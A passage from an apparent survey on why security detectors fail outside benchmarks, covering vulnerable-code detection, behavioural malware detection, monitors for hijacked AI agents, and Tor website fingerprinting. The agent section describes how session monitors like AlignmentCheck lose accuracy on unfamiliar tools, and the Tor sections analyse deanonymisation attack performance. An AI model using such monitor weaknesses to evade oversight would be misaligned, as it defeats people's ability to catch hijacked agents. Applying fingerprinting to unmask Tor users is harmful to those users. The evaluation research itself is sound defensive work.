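Other researchers have found similar drops. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) describes an earlier study in which four classifiers had near-perfect scores when trained and tested on the same dataset, but fell to chance level on others. In another study, on industrial devices, F1 scores fell by up to 30 points.

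### Vulnerable code with better labels

The best-known re-test of vulnerable-code detectors replaced a flawed dataset with a cleaner one. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined BigVul, a popular collection of functions from open-source software. Its creators labelled a function as vulnerable if a security fix changed it, but such fixes often change harmless code too. In a manual check by earlier researchers, only 25% of the "vulnerable" labels were correct. Also, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions were exact copies of training functions.

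Ding and colleagues built the PrimeVul dataset by merging BigVul with three similar collections and removing duplicates. They counted a function as vulnerable only if the fix changed that function alone, or if the public description of the vulnerability pointed to it. In manual checks, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct. They also put the newest code in the test set. The table shows the results for StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter language model for code.

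| Training data | Test data | F1 | Vulnerable functions found at a false positive rate of at most 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 0.683 | 30.9% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 0.031 | 3.2% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 0.181 | 10.4% |

The F1 scores exaggerate the drop because only 2.7% of PrimeVul's test functions are vulnerable, a smaller share than in BigVul. The last column avoids this distortion and still shows a large loss. Retraining on PrimeVul recovered only about 7 of the 28 points, so most of the gap comes from changing the test set rather than from the mismatch between training and test data. Part of PrimeVul's code also comes from BigVul, so the two datasets aren't independent. The experiment is better evidence that BigVul inflated scores than that detectors fail on unfamiliar code.

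PrimeVul also contains pairs, each with a vulnerable function and its repaired version. A detector gets credit for a pair only if it flags the vulnerable function and not the repaired one. After retraining, StarCoder2 did this for 2.3% of pairs and flagged neither function in 88%.

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested seven general or code-focused language models on pairs from six benchmarks, without training them for the task. Newer models have since replaced several of the seven. The table shows results on 1,000 pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk assembled from several sources. The last column subtracts the share of pairs in which the model got both answers wrong. Guessing scores zero on this measure, regardless of how often the guess is "vulnerable".

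| Model | F1 | Flagged both functions | Correct pairs | Correct minus reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.672 | 81.9% | 11.1% | 9.2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.667 | 53.0% | 25.4% | 21.7 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.661 | 67.0% | 17.3% | 12.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.628 | 53.3% | 17.7% | 15.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.608 | 67.4% | 8.2% | 2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.590 | 44.3% | 20.7% | 9.5 points |
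| Qwen3-Coder | 0.524 | 41.1% | 10.2% | 6.8 points |

GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 score mainly because it called most functions vulnerable. On these pairs, a program that flagged every function would have an F1 score of 0.67. Across all models and benchmarks, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both functions, but only 0.16 with the share of pairs it classified correctly.

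These results don't show how well a language model could find vulnerabilities if it had access to the whole program. Some functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, so nobody could judge those cases from the function alone. Cichoń and Dmitruk had no human scores for comparison. They cite a system of cooperating AI agents that got 64% of PrimeVul's pairs right after working out what the code was supposed to do. Still, the function text contains some usable information. A simple classifier that used the models' internal activations picked the vulnerable version in about 78% of pairs of nearly equal length, though it relied largely on code that the repairs had added.

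A language model's verdict on a program can also change after edits that leave the program's meaning unchanged, according to earlier findings noted in *Trusting the Tool* (2026).

### From the sandbox to users' computers

Some malware detectors classify a program by what it does when it runs, such as which files it creates and which processes it starts. Researchers usually record this behaviour in a sandbox, an isolated test machine. An antivirus product has to classify the program on the user's computer, where the program may behave differently.

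Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how this difference affects detectors in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*. An antivirus company had recorded about a million runs of some 26,000 programs on customers' Windows computers in more than 100 countries in 2018. About 900 of the programs were malicious. For training, the researchers also obtained recordings of roughly 150,000 programs from two commercial sandboxes. They trained detectors on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested them on later ones.

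The table shows recall at a 1% false positive rate for their best type of classifier, which counts short sequences of actions. In all the sandbox rows, the training recordings come from one sandbox.

| Training recordings | Test recordings | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | 93.2% |
| Sandbox | Sandbox, with the mix of malware families found on users' computers | 63.2% |
| Sandbox | Users' computers | 16.7% |
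| Users' computers | Users' computers | 49.5% |

Performance fell 30 points when the mix of malware changed, before the recordings came from another machine. The company's product had already handled the programs it could identify, so its behavioural detector received only the difficult ones. The harmless programs were difficult too. Almost 8% came from Microsoft, and nearly all of those were updates to Windows Defender, which change sensitive parts of the system much as malware does.

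The last row is the check with training data from the target. It suggests that the wrong training data lowered performance by about 33 points, and that this detection task is hard even with the right data. An antivirus company could probably do better, since the researchers had only about 500 malicious programs from users' computers for training. Recall rose from 35% to 41% to 46% as they used a quarter, half and all of the training data. All four figures in the table may be slightly high, because the researchers used test results to choose the classifiers' settings.

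The 17% recall applies only to malware that reaches this stage, so the product as a whole can miss far less than 83% of all malware. If earlier checks stopped 95% of it and the behavioural detector caught 17% of the remainder, the product would stop about 96% in total. If the detector's recall were 49%, the total would be about 97.5%.

Kaya and colleagues found patterns that predicted malware only in the sandboxes. One file name appeared in 9% of the programs from one sandbox, always with malware, but never with malware on users' computers. The name seemed to come from software installed on the test machine. Sandbox-trained classifiers also treated very short recordings as a sign of malware, because some malware stops early when it detects a sandbox. On users' computers, short recordings were no more likely than others to come from malware.

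Rejecting unfamiliar cases didn't solve the problem. A rule tuned to reject 15% of sandbox recordings rejected 68% of the malicious recordings from users' computers, and recall on the rest was still only 25.6%.

### Hijacked AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks by calling tools, such as an email program or a payment service. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors that check for hijacked agents by reading the record of these calls after a session ends.

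The study used AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 artificial sessions in five fields, including banking and medicine. The simplest detector used ten measurements of behaviour, such as the number of calls and the length of the tools' outputs. A combined detector also used how often each tool was used. A sequence detector applied a neural network to the order of the tools, and other detectors analysed the text.

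In the first test, attacks were rare, making up 2% of sessions. The combined detector had a precision of 7.6%, and the sequence detector had 23.8%. Only one detector in this comparison exceeded 50%. It used the words in each session, and later tests cast doubt on what it had learned.

In the second test, Abbasi and colleagues replaced a growing share of the known tool names in the test data with an "unknown" marker, because a company may give its agents new tools after training a detector. The table shows AUROC, with the false positive rate at the original alarm threshold in brackets.

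| Detector | All tools known | No tools known |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 0.936 (4.5%) | 0.674 (73.7%) |
| Combined | 0.879 (19.2%) | 0.787 (65.7%) |
| Behaviour only | 0.830 (28.4%) | 0.830 (28.4%) |

The ranking of the three detectors reversed completely as the share of tool calls involving unfamiliar tools grew. When that share reached roughly half, the combined detector fell behind the behaviour-only one, and the sequence detector fell behind the combined one.

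This was mostly because every tool was known during training, so the sequence detector had never learned how to treat the "unknown" marker. Randomly replacing a fifth of the tool names with the marker during training raised AUROC with no known tools to 0.794 and kept the false positive rate between 5% and 7%. The sequence detector then outperformed the original combined detector again, though it still trailed the behaviour-only one, and it performed no worse than before when all tools were known.

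Abbasi and colleagues also held out one field at a time, together with all its tools. The combined detector ranked below the behaviour-only one in all five fields, and the sequence detector ranked below both. But a similar test on another benchmark, AgentDojo, didn't consistently reproduce the reversal between the combined and behaviour-only detectors.

In the third test, the detectors moved from AgentDrift to AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of real agents. The last column shows results for the check that used training data from the target benchmark. The table also includes AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. The researchers did not train it on either benchmark.

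| Detector | AUROC on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo | AUROC on AgentDojo after training there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Words | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.856 | 0.930 | – |

None of the trained detectors was better than guessing after the move. The last column shows that the word-based and sequence detectors could learn to classify AgentDojo sessions when trained on them. The evidence is weaker for the behaviour-only detector, which did only moderately well after that training.

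The word-based detector was nearly perfect on both benchmarks because the wording of a session revealed whether it was an attack. In AgentDrift, each kind of session had its own templates. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in no harmless session.

The two benchmarks also differ in what counts as a hijacked session, and only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools appear in AgentDrift, so the test doesn't isolate one cause of failure. Abbasi and colleagues tested transfer between the benchmarks in only one direction.

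AlignmentCheck's result shows that a detector can rank sessions well on both benchmarks, though the result may be slightly optimistic because Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo. At a 2% attack rate, however, most of AlignmentCheck's alarms would be false. The version in the table would have a precision of 9.6% on AgentDojo with its standard decision rule. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the language model, precision was 32% on AgentDojo but 5.4% on AgentDrift.

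### Training on more varied data

Training on several sources might force a classifier to ignore the peculiarities of each. In website fingerprinting, training on many pages of a site recovered much of the performance lost on unseen pages. Adding training data from a second sandbox helped far less in malware detection. The best classifier that Kaya and colleagues trained on both sandboxes caught 17.5% of malware on users' computers, compared with 16.7% or 17.3% for training on a single sandbox, depending on which one.

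The two sandboxes were probably too similar, since recordings of the same malware family differed less between them than between a sandbox and a user's computer. The researchers then gave more weight to families common on users' computers and trained the classifier to treat two sandbox recordings of one program alike. Together these changes raised recall from 16.7% to about 22%, still less than half the recall achieved by training on recordings from users' computers.

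Variety within the target setting was more useful. Recall was 43.0% with one recording per program from users' computers, 49.5% with up to four, and 49.9% with up to sixteen. When few of these recordings were available, adjusting a sandbox-trained classifier on them gave 3 to 5% higher recall than training on them alone.

Using a second sandbox to choose settings also helped the type of classifier that counts action sequences. Its recall on users' computers rose from 11.2% to 13.9% in one case and from 7.5% to 14.2% in the other. This method didn't help every type of classifier, but it needs no recordings from users.

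### Whether the ranking survives

Inflated benchmark scores can still show which method is better, as researchers often argue, but only if the inflation is similar for every method. The table compares the leading detector in each original test with a rival. The vulnerability row uses models retrained on PrimeVul and shows the share of vulnerable functions found at a false positive rate of at most 0.5%. For malware, the researchers used the training sandbox to choose settings.

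| Move | Leader before the move | Rival | Lead kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion data, 2017 to 2018 | XGBoost: 72.3% → 61.7% | Random forest: 68.0% → 78.7% | No |
| Intrusion data, 2018 to 2017 | Random forest: 79.0% → 65.8% | XGBoost: 68.0% → 54.3% | Yes |
| BigVul to PrimeVul | CodeGen2.5: 38.3% → 8.5% | CodeBERT: 18.2% → 11.2% | No |
| First sandbox to users' computers | Action sequences: 95.0% → 11.2% | Attention network: 93.2% → 4.5% | Yes |
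| Second sandbox to users' computers | Action sequences: 92.6% → 7.5% | Attention network: 90.8% → 11.4% | No |
| Known to unknown agent tools | Sequence: 0.936 → 0.674 | Behaviour only: 0.830 → 0.830 | No |

The agent result is the strongest evidence against the defence because the sequence detector began with a large lead, the test changed only the tool names, and the researchers identified the cause. The malware reversal is less surprising because the two classifiers were less than two points apart in the sandbox, and the final test had only about 400 malicious programs.

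On PrimeVul, CodeBERT found 78 of 695 vulnerable functions and CodeGen2.5 found 59. CodeBERT's lead may be partly chance, but CodeGen2.5 no longer had the advantage it had on BigVul, where it found more than twice as many as CodeBERT. A developer who relied on BigVul might have paid for CodeGen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, when CodeBERT, with 125 million, would have done at least as well.

The intrusion studies had conflicting results on which method transfers better. The random forest beat XGBoost in both directions in the test by Campos but lost to it in both directions in the test by Atif and Ali. The studies used different datasets and features, so a benchmark win for either method is weak evidence for choosing it on another network.

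Some model rankings do carry over to other datasets. Cichoń and Dmitruk found fair agreement between their six vulnerability benchmarks when they ranked models by correct pairs. Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.65, and random rankings would exceed 0.33 only 5% of the time. The agreement was coarse, since only 3 of the 36 differences between models ranked next to each other were large enough to rule out chance. Changing the measure affected the rankings more than changing the dataset did. On every benchmark, the model with the highest F1 score was different from the one with the most correct pairs.

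## Website fingerprinting measured on live Tor traffic

No dataset of real Tor traffic pairs what a fingerprinting attacker would record with the website each user was visiting. Traces from an entry relay have no labels, and traces from an exit relay come from the wrong end of the circuit. Researchers have worked around this in different ways and reached conflicting conclusions. Studies at exit relays found that the attack works well for only a few popular websites, while *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, which used an entry relay, found it highly effective. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the attacker has to recognise and how rare the targets are.

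### One week at an exit relay

Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, ran the first fingerprinting test on real users' traffic. In one week of July 2020, their exit relay carried 3.9 million traces to 671,149 websites. They labelled each trace with the first domain that the relay looked up for the circuit. Their attack, Triplet Fingerprinting, learned continuously:

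1. A neural network turns each trace into a list of 64 numbers. Its training brings lists from the same website closer together and moves lists from different websites apart.
2. For each monitored website, the software keeps the average of all the lists so far.
3. When a new trace arrives, the software guesses the website with the nearest average, or "unmonitored" if none is near enough.
4. The software then uses the true label to update the average, and deletes the trace.

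The attack guessed the website behind each trace before learning from that trace, so it was always tested on traffic newer than its training data. The researchers chose the 100 websites that people had visited most through the relay on one day. Accuracy was above 95% when the attack monitored five of these websites, below 80% for 25 and about 60% for all 100. Part of the decline is probably due to how accuracy was measured, because an attack that monitors fewer websites gets more credit for answering "unmonitored".

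Accuracy was even more misleading for a second list, which the researchers sampled from the 100,000 most visited websites. It was again about 60%, but the attack missed more than three quarters of the visits to 262 of the 307 websites that appeared in the test. One very busy website, which the attack almost never missed, raised the overall accuracy. The researchers suspected that this website handled Tor Browser's update checks.

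They also measured average precision, which is the area under the precision–recall curve and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The attack now only had to decide whether a trace came from any of the monitored websites. On the second list, average precision never rose much above 0.1. For five of the popular websites, it was 0.82 according to the paper's text but 0.67 in its graph.

A real attacker would have to use the classifier at the entry relay, where the same page load produces a different record. Suppose a cell takes 40 milliseconds to travel between the two relays. The exit relay sends three cells of data at 0, 10 and 20 milliseconds, then receives three requests at 50, 60 and 70. The entry relay forwarded those requests at 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds and received the data at 40, 50 and 60, so its record has the requests first.

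Cherubin and colleagues tested how well a classifier trained at the exit relay works at the entry relay, in a closed world of page loads by their own automated browser. With 50 websites, its accuracy was 76.2% at the exit relay and 65.1% at the entry relay. With 750 websites, the figures were 52.2% and 34.1%. Their main results are therefore probably somewhat too high for an attacker at the entry relay who uses the same method.

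### Training on crawls and on real visits

In April 2021, Cherubin and colleagues compared classifiers trained on synthetic traces with classifiers trained on genuine ones. An automated browser loaded 1,000 web addresses ten times each, which produced visits to 1,074 domains. Real users of the exit relay visited only 183 of those domains in the test week, although the relay carried almost 1.2 million traces. The researchers then drew ten random sets of five websites, each with at least 100 genuine visits, and tested whether the classifiers could tell visits to a set from all other traffic.

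On the set that was easiest for the attack, the classifier trained only on synthetic traces had an average precision of 0.03. The classifier trained on genuine traces reached 0.52, as did a third that started with synthetic traces and continued training on genuine ones.

This is strong evidence that a classifier trained on a small crawl works badly on real users' traffic, but it doesn't show how much of the harm came from automation. For most sites, the crawl had about ten visits to a single address. The genuine data had many more visits, to whatever pages people opened, and kept growing during the test. A larger crawl covering many pages per site might have done much better, as Mitseva and Panchenko found in their tests of subpages.

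The choice of websites mattered about as much as the training data. With genuine training traces, the six best sets had average precisions of 0.52, 0.42, 0.41, 0.11, 0.05 and 0.02. For an attacker interested in one particular website, the attack could therefore work fairly well or hardly at all.

### Fourteen million circuits

Cherubin and colleagues kept no traces, so nobody could test another classifier on the same traffic. Jansen and colleagues made such comparisons possible with GTT23, a dataset of genuine traces from eight exit relays over 13 weeks in 2023. They presented it at a conference on internet measurement in March 2026, two years after they first offered it to other researchers.

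GTT23 contains 13.9 million circuits to 1.1 million domains. The next largest of the 28 datasets surveyed has 2.3 million traces, all from an automated browser. Some earlier researchers tried to choose realistic pages. One team collected about 210,000 addresses from real Tor users' requests, but had a program visit them. Only two teams studied how different versions of Tor Browser affect an attack.

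About 80% of the domains in GTT23 appear only once. The relays recorded between 2% and 20% of circuits, depending on the week, so many of these domains probably had other, unrecorded visits. But Cherubin and colleagues also found that 80% of websites had just one visit in a full day at their relay. An attacker who relies on exit traffic would therefore struggle to collect enough training examples for most websites.

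The median circuit carried only 25 cells, enough for about 10 kilobytes of data. More than 90% of web pages are larger than 450 kilobytes, so most circuits can't have carried a full page. Many were probably failed connections or other kinds of traffic, and an attacker can discard them by length.

The longer circuits also differ from those produced by a crawl. For more than half of the domains with at least two circuits, the standard deviation of circuit length exceeded the mean. After leaving out short circuits and rare domains, Jansen and colleagues compared GTT23 with two synthetic datasets that include several pages per website. The median domain made up 0.05% of the traces in GTT23, but 0.4% and 1% in the synthetic datasets. A classifier therefore needs a much lower false positive rate on genuine traffic to reach the same precision.

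GTT23 can't show how well an attacker could follow one person. Cui and colleagues point out that an exit relay's records don't reveal which visits came from the same user, so the dataset is better suited to studying Tor users as a group.

### Shifting exit traces to the entry relay

GTT23's traces are correctly labeled, but they were not recorded at the entry relay, where an attacker would observe traffic. Jansen's *CELLSHIFT* (2026) introduced a way to estimate what the entry relay would have recorded. The method calculates a circuit's round-trip time from the delay between certain cells and the client's automatic replies, then adjusts the time of every cell and sorts the cells again. It also adds several versions of each trace to the training data, using delays from other circuits, so that a classifier learns to ignore network speed.

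Jansen checked the adjustment on 31,680 automated page loads recorded at both ends of the same circuit. The exit and entry records differed in direction of travel at 147 positions on average, and the adjustment reduced this to 126. Classifiers trained on real entry traces were 1 to 7 percentage points more accurate on adjusted exit traces than on raw ones. The adjusted traces are therefore better, though still imperfect, substitutes for entry traces.

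The next table shows closed-world accuracy on crawled pages and on GTT23. The crawl had 421 pages with 60 training traces each. Jansen took the 100 most visited websites from GTT23, with 800 training traces each, and used only circuits of at least 1,000 cells.

| Classifier | Crawl, raw training traces | Crawl, improved training traces | GTT23, raw training traces | GTT23, improved training traces |
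|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fingerprinting | 79% | 90% | 46% | 70% |
| NetCLR | 78% | 91% | 42% | 67% |
| Var-CNN | 78% | 91% | 36% | 59% |
| ARES | 36% | 61% | 8% | 17% |
| Robust Fingerprinting | 37% | 73% | 11% | 16% |

Every classifier did much worse on the genuine traffic in GTT23 than on the crawl, even though GTT23 had fewer classes and over ten times as many training traces per class. One reason may be that a class in GTT23 covers every page on a website, while a class in the crawl was a single page. GTT23 also reflects different browsers, interrupted page loads and other user behavior.

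The gain from 46% to 70% could be partly an artefact, because Jansen used CellShift to prepare both the improved training traces and the GTT23 test traces, and the classifier might have learned patterns that CellShift introduced. This can't explain the whole gain, since the same training method raised Deep Fingerprinting's accuracy by 11 points in the crawl test, where the test traces came from a real entry relay.

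Jansen's most realistic test kept traces in date order and websites at their natural frequency. In the first round, Jansen trained a separate Deep Fingerprinting classifier for each of the 200 most popular websites, using traces from week 1, and tested it on traces up to week 7. The second round used week 7 for training and later weeks for testing. Each round had around 900,000 test traces.

Jansen compared three kinds of training data. One kind came from Retracer, an earlier tool that Jansen, Wails and Johnson developed for the same purpose in *Repositioning Real-World Website Fingerprinting on Tor* (2024). Retracer replays exit traces in a simulated Tor network and records them at the simulated entry relay. The table gives medians over 380 classifiers for each kind of training data. The last column is the highest precision a classifier could reach while finding at least 20% of visits.

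| Training traces | Recall | Precision | Average precision | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw exit traces | 22% | 30% | 0.14 | 23% |
| Retracer | 24% | 19% | 0.11 | 17% |
| CellShift | 66% | 21% | 0.30 | 49% |

With the best training data, the typical classifier found two thirds of the visits to its website, but about four in five of its alarms were false. A stricter threshold could raise the share of correct alarms to about half. The websites tested were among the most popular in the dataset, and precision would probably be lower for less popular ones.

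### Genuine background traffic at an entry relay

*Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* describes a different compromise, with synthetic traces for the monitored pages and genuine traffic for everything else, both recorded at an entry relay.

The researchers had three of their own computers, in Canada, Australia and Britain, repeatedly load 103 pages. The relay saved traffic from all other users as the unmonitored class, without recording where it went. In the main test, the researchers trained classifiers on the Australian visits and tested them on the Canadian ones. They also left a month between the other users' traffic used for training and that used for testing.

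The table compares this test with an ordinary laboratory test on an older crawl of 95 websites. Precision is calculated at an assumed base rate of 9%, or ten unmonitored visits for each monitored one.

| Attack | Precision, laboratory | Recall, laboratory | Precision, genuine background | Recall, genuine background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fingerprinting | 95.1% | 94.0% | 95.6% | 92.2% |
| Tik-Tok | 94.7% | 89.6% | 90.1% | 84.4% |
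| k-fingerprinting | 86.1% | 79.1% | 71.7% | 30.7% |
| Robust Fingerprinting | 96.9% | 95.8% | 8.9% | 3.1% |
| Holmes | 97.0% | 93.1% | 17.6% | 0.4% |

Deep Fingerprinting did almost as well as in the laboratory, but Robust Fingerprinting and Holmes, which had the best laboratory scores, failed almost completely. All five attacks had recall above 91% when training and testing both mixed Australian and Canadian visits, so the genuine background did not cause the failures. Robust Fingerprinting and Holmes rely heavily on timing, and a round trip to the relay took about 150 milliseconds longer from Australia. Deep Fingerprinting uses only the direction of each cell.

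An entry relay's operator can also tell a user's circuits apart, whereas an internet provider sees them mixed together. This matters when a user has several tabs open, because Tor Browser normally uses a separate circuit for each website in the address bar. When the researchers imitated an internet provider by merging circuits that were active at the same time, Deep Fingerprinting still had 93.6% precision and 90.5% recall. But they used their own computers' logs to find where each monitored visit began and ended, and the relay's records to divide up the rest. A real provider has neither, so the test doesn't show how well an attack would work on a continuous stream of traffic.

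### Pages, websites and the choice of training data

The main test by Cherubin and colleagues, Jansen's date-ordered test and the entry-relay test differ in several ways at once.

| Feature of the test | Cherubin and colleagues | Jansen | *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attack had to name | Website (domain) | Website (domain) | Single page |
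| Monitored visits | Genuine | Genuine | Synthetic |
| Unmonitored visits | Genuine | Genuine | Genuine |
| Relay position | Exit | Exit, adjusted to entry | Entry |
| Filtering | No minimum length reported | Only circuits of 1,000 cells or more, about one in six | About 1% of background circuits kept, or 0.1% in a later dataset |
| Base rate | As observed | As observed | Set at 9% |

Most of the filtering at the entry relay removed circuits with fewer than 200 cells. The smallest monitored page produced about 300 cells, so an attacker could safely ignore these circuits. Keeping them would have made the attack look better, since a classifier can easily tell them from a page load. The 9% base rate applies only to the traces that remain after filtering, and monitored visits would be a far smaller share of all circuits.

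*Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* blames the weaker results of Cherubin and colleagues on how they trained their attacker. The paper makes three criticisms:

- The attacker trained on traces from an exit relay but had to recognise traces at an entry relay.
- An exit relay shows only the domain, so the attacker had to treat all pages on a website as one class. The classifier might never have seen the particular page that appeared in the test.
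- Some websites had as few as ten training traces.

A real attacker could avoid all three problems by crawling the pages of interest and recording the visits at an entry relay. The paper therefore calls the exit-based training an unnecessary handicap.

For their main results from 2020, Cherubin and colleagues trained and tested at the same exit relay, and accuracy still fell below 80% with 25 websites, so a change of position between training and testing can't explain those results. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* lists their test traffic as synthetic visits at an entry relay in its comparison of designs, but that was true only of their last experiment.

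The paper also concludes that position mattered little, because attacks still did poorly after Retracer had corrected for it. Jansen later found that Retracer leaves out many of a circuit's control cells, and that its output resembled real entry traces less than the raw exit traces did. Position may therefore have mattered more in tests at the entry relay than the paper suggests.

A lack of training data can't be the whole explanation either. In Jansen's closed-world test, the best classifier was only 70% accurate even with 800 training traces per website.

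That leaves two likely causes, the domain labels and the variety in real people's browsing. Existing data can't separate their effects because genuine traces have only domain labels, and the traces with page labels are synthetic.

Whether domain labels are a handicap also depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker looking for readers of a single protest guide can train on that page, but one who wants to know whether a person uses a website at all has to recognise visits to any of its pages. Mitseva and Panchenko found that a classifier trained on one page of a site often fails on the others. The entry-relay test used the same pages for training and testing, so it didn't measure performance on this harder task.

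The researchers at the entry relay defend their synthetic visits on the grounds that Tor Browser gives users similar settings and deletes cookies when it closes, so a program and a person should receive much the same page. They controlled Tor Browser from inside with a script because websites sometimes respond differently to the usual automation software. They accept that real users interrupt page loads and that their test doesn't cover pages whose content changes from visit to visit. Their false positive rate comes from real traffic, but their recall comes from clean visits by a program and is probably too high for real users. They say the next step is to test genuine visits with reliable page labels.

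### The same attack at lower base rates

The result at the entry relay also depends on the 9% base rate. Readers can estimate the false positive rate from the published precision and recall, if they ignore cases in which the classifier confused one monitored page with another:

false positive rate = recall × (1 / precision − 1) / 10 = 0.922 × (1 / 0.956 − 1) / 10 ≈ 0.42%

The paper also reports that Deep Fingerprinting's precision is 98.7% when monitored and unmonitored visits are equal in number. Using both precisions separates the confused pages from the false positives, which lowers the estimated false positive rate to about 0.34%. The table applies each estimate to rarer targets at the same alarm threshold. Only the first row contains a published result.

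| Unmonitored visits per monitored visit | Precision, ignoring confused pages | Precision, counting confused pages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| 100 | 68% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 21% |

An attacker who watches everyone would face a less favorable ratio than ten unmonitored visits for each monitored one. The researchers chose monitored pages from websites outside the 10,000 most popular, so that few real users would visit them by chance. They reason that any one of these pages can attract at most one visit in 10,000, if the popularity ranking holds for Tor. By the same reasoning, all 103 pages together can attract at most about 1% of visits, which means nearly 100 unmonitored visits for each monitored one. The researchers expect the true share to be much smaller.

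Precision would also fall if real users' visits were harder to recognise. At 100 unmonitored visits per monitored one, halving the recall with the same false positive rate would lower precision from the 68% in the table to about 52%.

A stricter threshold would help the attacker. With 20,000 background traces for training, Deep Fingerprinting found 90% of monitored visits with about 80% precision when there were 100 unmonitored visits for each monitored one. When the researchers lowered the false positive rate to about 0.05%, the attack still correctly identified at least three quarters of the visits to 71% of the pages. If overall recall were 70% at that setting, precision would be about 58% even with 1,000 unmonitored visits for each monitored one. This estimate is uncertain because, at that rate, even the entire background dataset of 79,833 traces would produce only about 40 false positives.

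The number of false alarms matters as well as their share. The relay handled about 1.3 million client circuits a day, of which roughly 13,000 would remain after filtering. If one visit in 1,001 were to a monitored page, the attack would raise about 12 correct alarms and 55 false ones each day at the original threshold. An attacker with other evidence could check 67 alarms a day. But this relay had only about 30,000 client connections a day, around 1% of the number of people who use Tor daily. Surveillance of the whole network would produce thousands of false alarms every day.

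### Traffic split between two entry relays

Conflux, a newer Tor feature meant to speed up browsing, makes the attack harder for an entry relay. It can split a page load over two circuits with different entry relays. It usually sends data over the faster circuit but can switch during the page load, so each entry relay may see only fragments. An internet provider still sees all the traffic because both circuits pass through the user's connection.

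*Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* includes a second dataset, collected after Conflux was in wide use. On this dataset, Deep Fingerprinting's precision fell to 55.8% and its recall to 28.7%, again with training in Australia, testing in Canada and ten unmonitored visits for each monitored one. In about 65% of the monitored visits, less than half of the page load passed through the researchers' relay.

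An attacker can recover much of this loss with a fast relay. The researchers added 128 milliseconds of delay to the connections between their Canadian computer and all competing entry relays. Conflux then sent more traffic through their own relay, especially at the start of a page load, the most useful part for fingerprinting. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, Deep Fingerprinting's recall rose from 18.9% to 73.6%, and Robust Fingerprinting's rose from 52.2% to 88.1%.

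The delay was artificial, and a real attacker would need a relay naturally much closer to the user than the other relay. The researchers had also changed their Tor software so that one of the two circuits always went through their relay. Most users will never connect to a particular attacker's relay, although those who do usually keep using it for months.

### What researchers can safely record

To label genuine traces at an entry relay, researchers would have to link users to the websites they visit, which Tor is designed to prevent. Each team avoided this by giving up some realism or openness.

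Cherubin and colleagues replaced every domain with a code that depended on a secret key, then destroyed the key afterwards. At the entry relay, they classified only circuits from their own browser, which identified itself with a special cell. They consulted the Tor Research Safety Board, which advises researchers on the risks of studying the network. Its reviewers considered the remaining risk small because an intruder would have needed to break into the computer during the experiment to steal the trained classifiers.

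The reviewers suggested recruiting volunteers to share their traffic. The researchers decided against it because volunteers would not reflect the range of people and browsers on Tor. Jansen and colleagues rejected the same idea for GTT23, partly because research on volunteers would bring its own risks.

These precautions limited what Cherubin and colleagues could learn. The researchers destroyed the classifiers after the test, so nobody can repeat it. They also couldn't find out which websites were easy to recognise, or why, because they didn't know the websites' names.

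GTT23 keeps the traces but has similar protections. Jansen and colleagues recorded only a random sample of circuits, so knowing that someone used the relays is not enough for anyone, including that user, to be sure that they are in the dataset. The team left out exact dates and replaced domains with codes that they can no longer reverse. The Tor Research Safety Board did not object to the final plan, and preferred that the team share the data only with verified researchers on request. When the team announced the project to the Tor community, the main response was a request to collect more data, which they declined.

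Some risk remains because someone who had recorded a user's traffic during the same weeks could try to match it to a trace in GTT23. The code would still hide the website's name, unless that person could also match the code to traffic from a known website. Jansen and colleagues thought this unlikely to work on a large scale. The codes also prevent researchers from using GTT23 to test an attack on a particular sensitive website.

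*Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* collected traffic at the entry relay without saving users' internet addresses or trying to identify their destinations. The researchers removed the circuit numbers and shuffled the traces before sharing them, and restricted access to the genuine traffic for a year. Because the genuine traffic has no destination labels, they can't tell whether some apparent false positives were real visits to monitored pages. Six of the 103 pages never reached 75% recall in one test, possibly because real visits to them had ended up among the unmonitored training examples.

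Attackers don't have to follow these rules. They can store complete traces for months, use them to train better classifiers, and test those classifiers on people whose browsing they already know. Cherubin and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker with such an archive could improve the attack more than they had been able to.

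## What a realistic evaluation requires

Researchers already know how to avoid most of the faults in laboratory tests, but nearly every remedy requires them to give up data, time or a high score. The table sets out a ten-step procedure.

| Step | Fault it removes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State who will use the detector, on what and for how long | Claims that go beyond the test | A narrower claim |
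| 2. Sample from that population, or measure the gap to it | Sampling bias | Access to private data |
| 3. Split by date | Training on the future | Less training data, and a long wait for later files |
| 4. Hold out whole classes, sources and sites | Leakage and shortcuts | Many training runs |
| 5. Estimate the base rate, with a range | Inflated precision | A separate survey |
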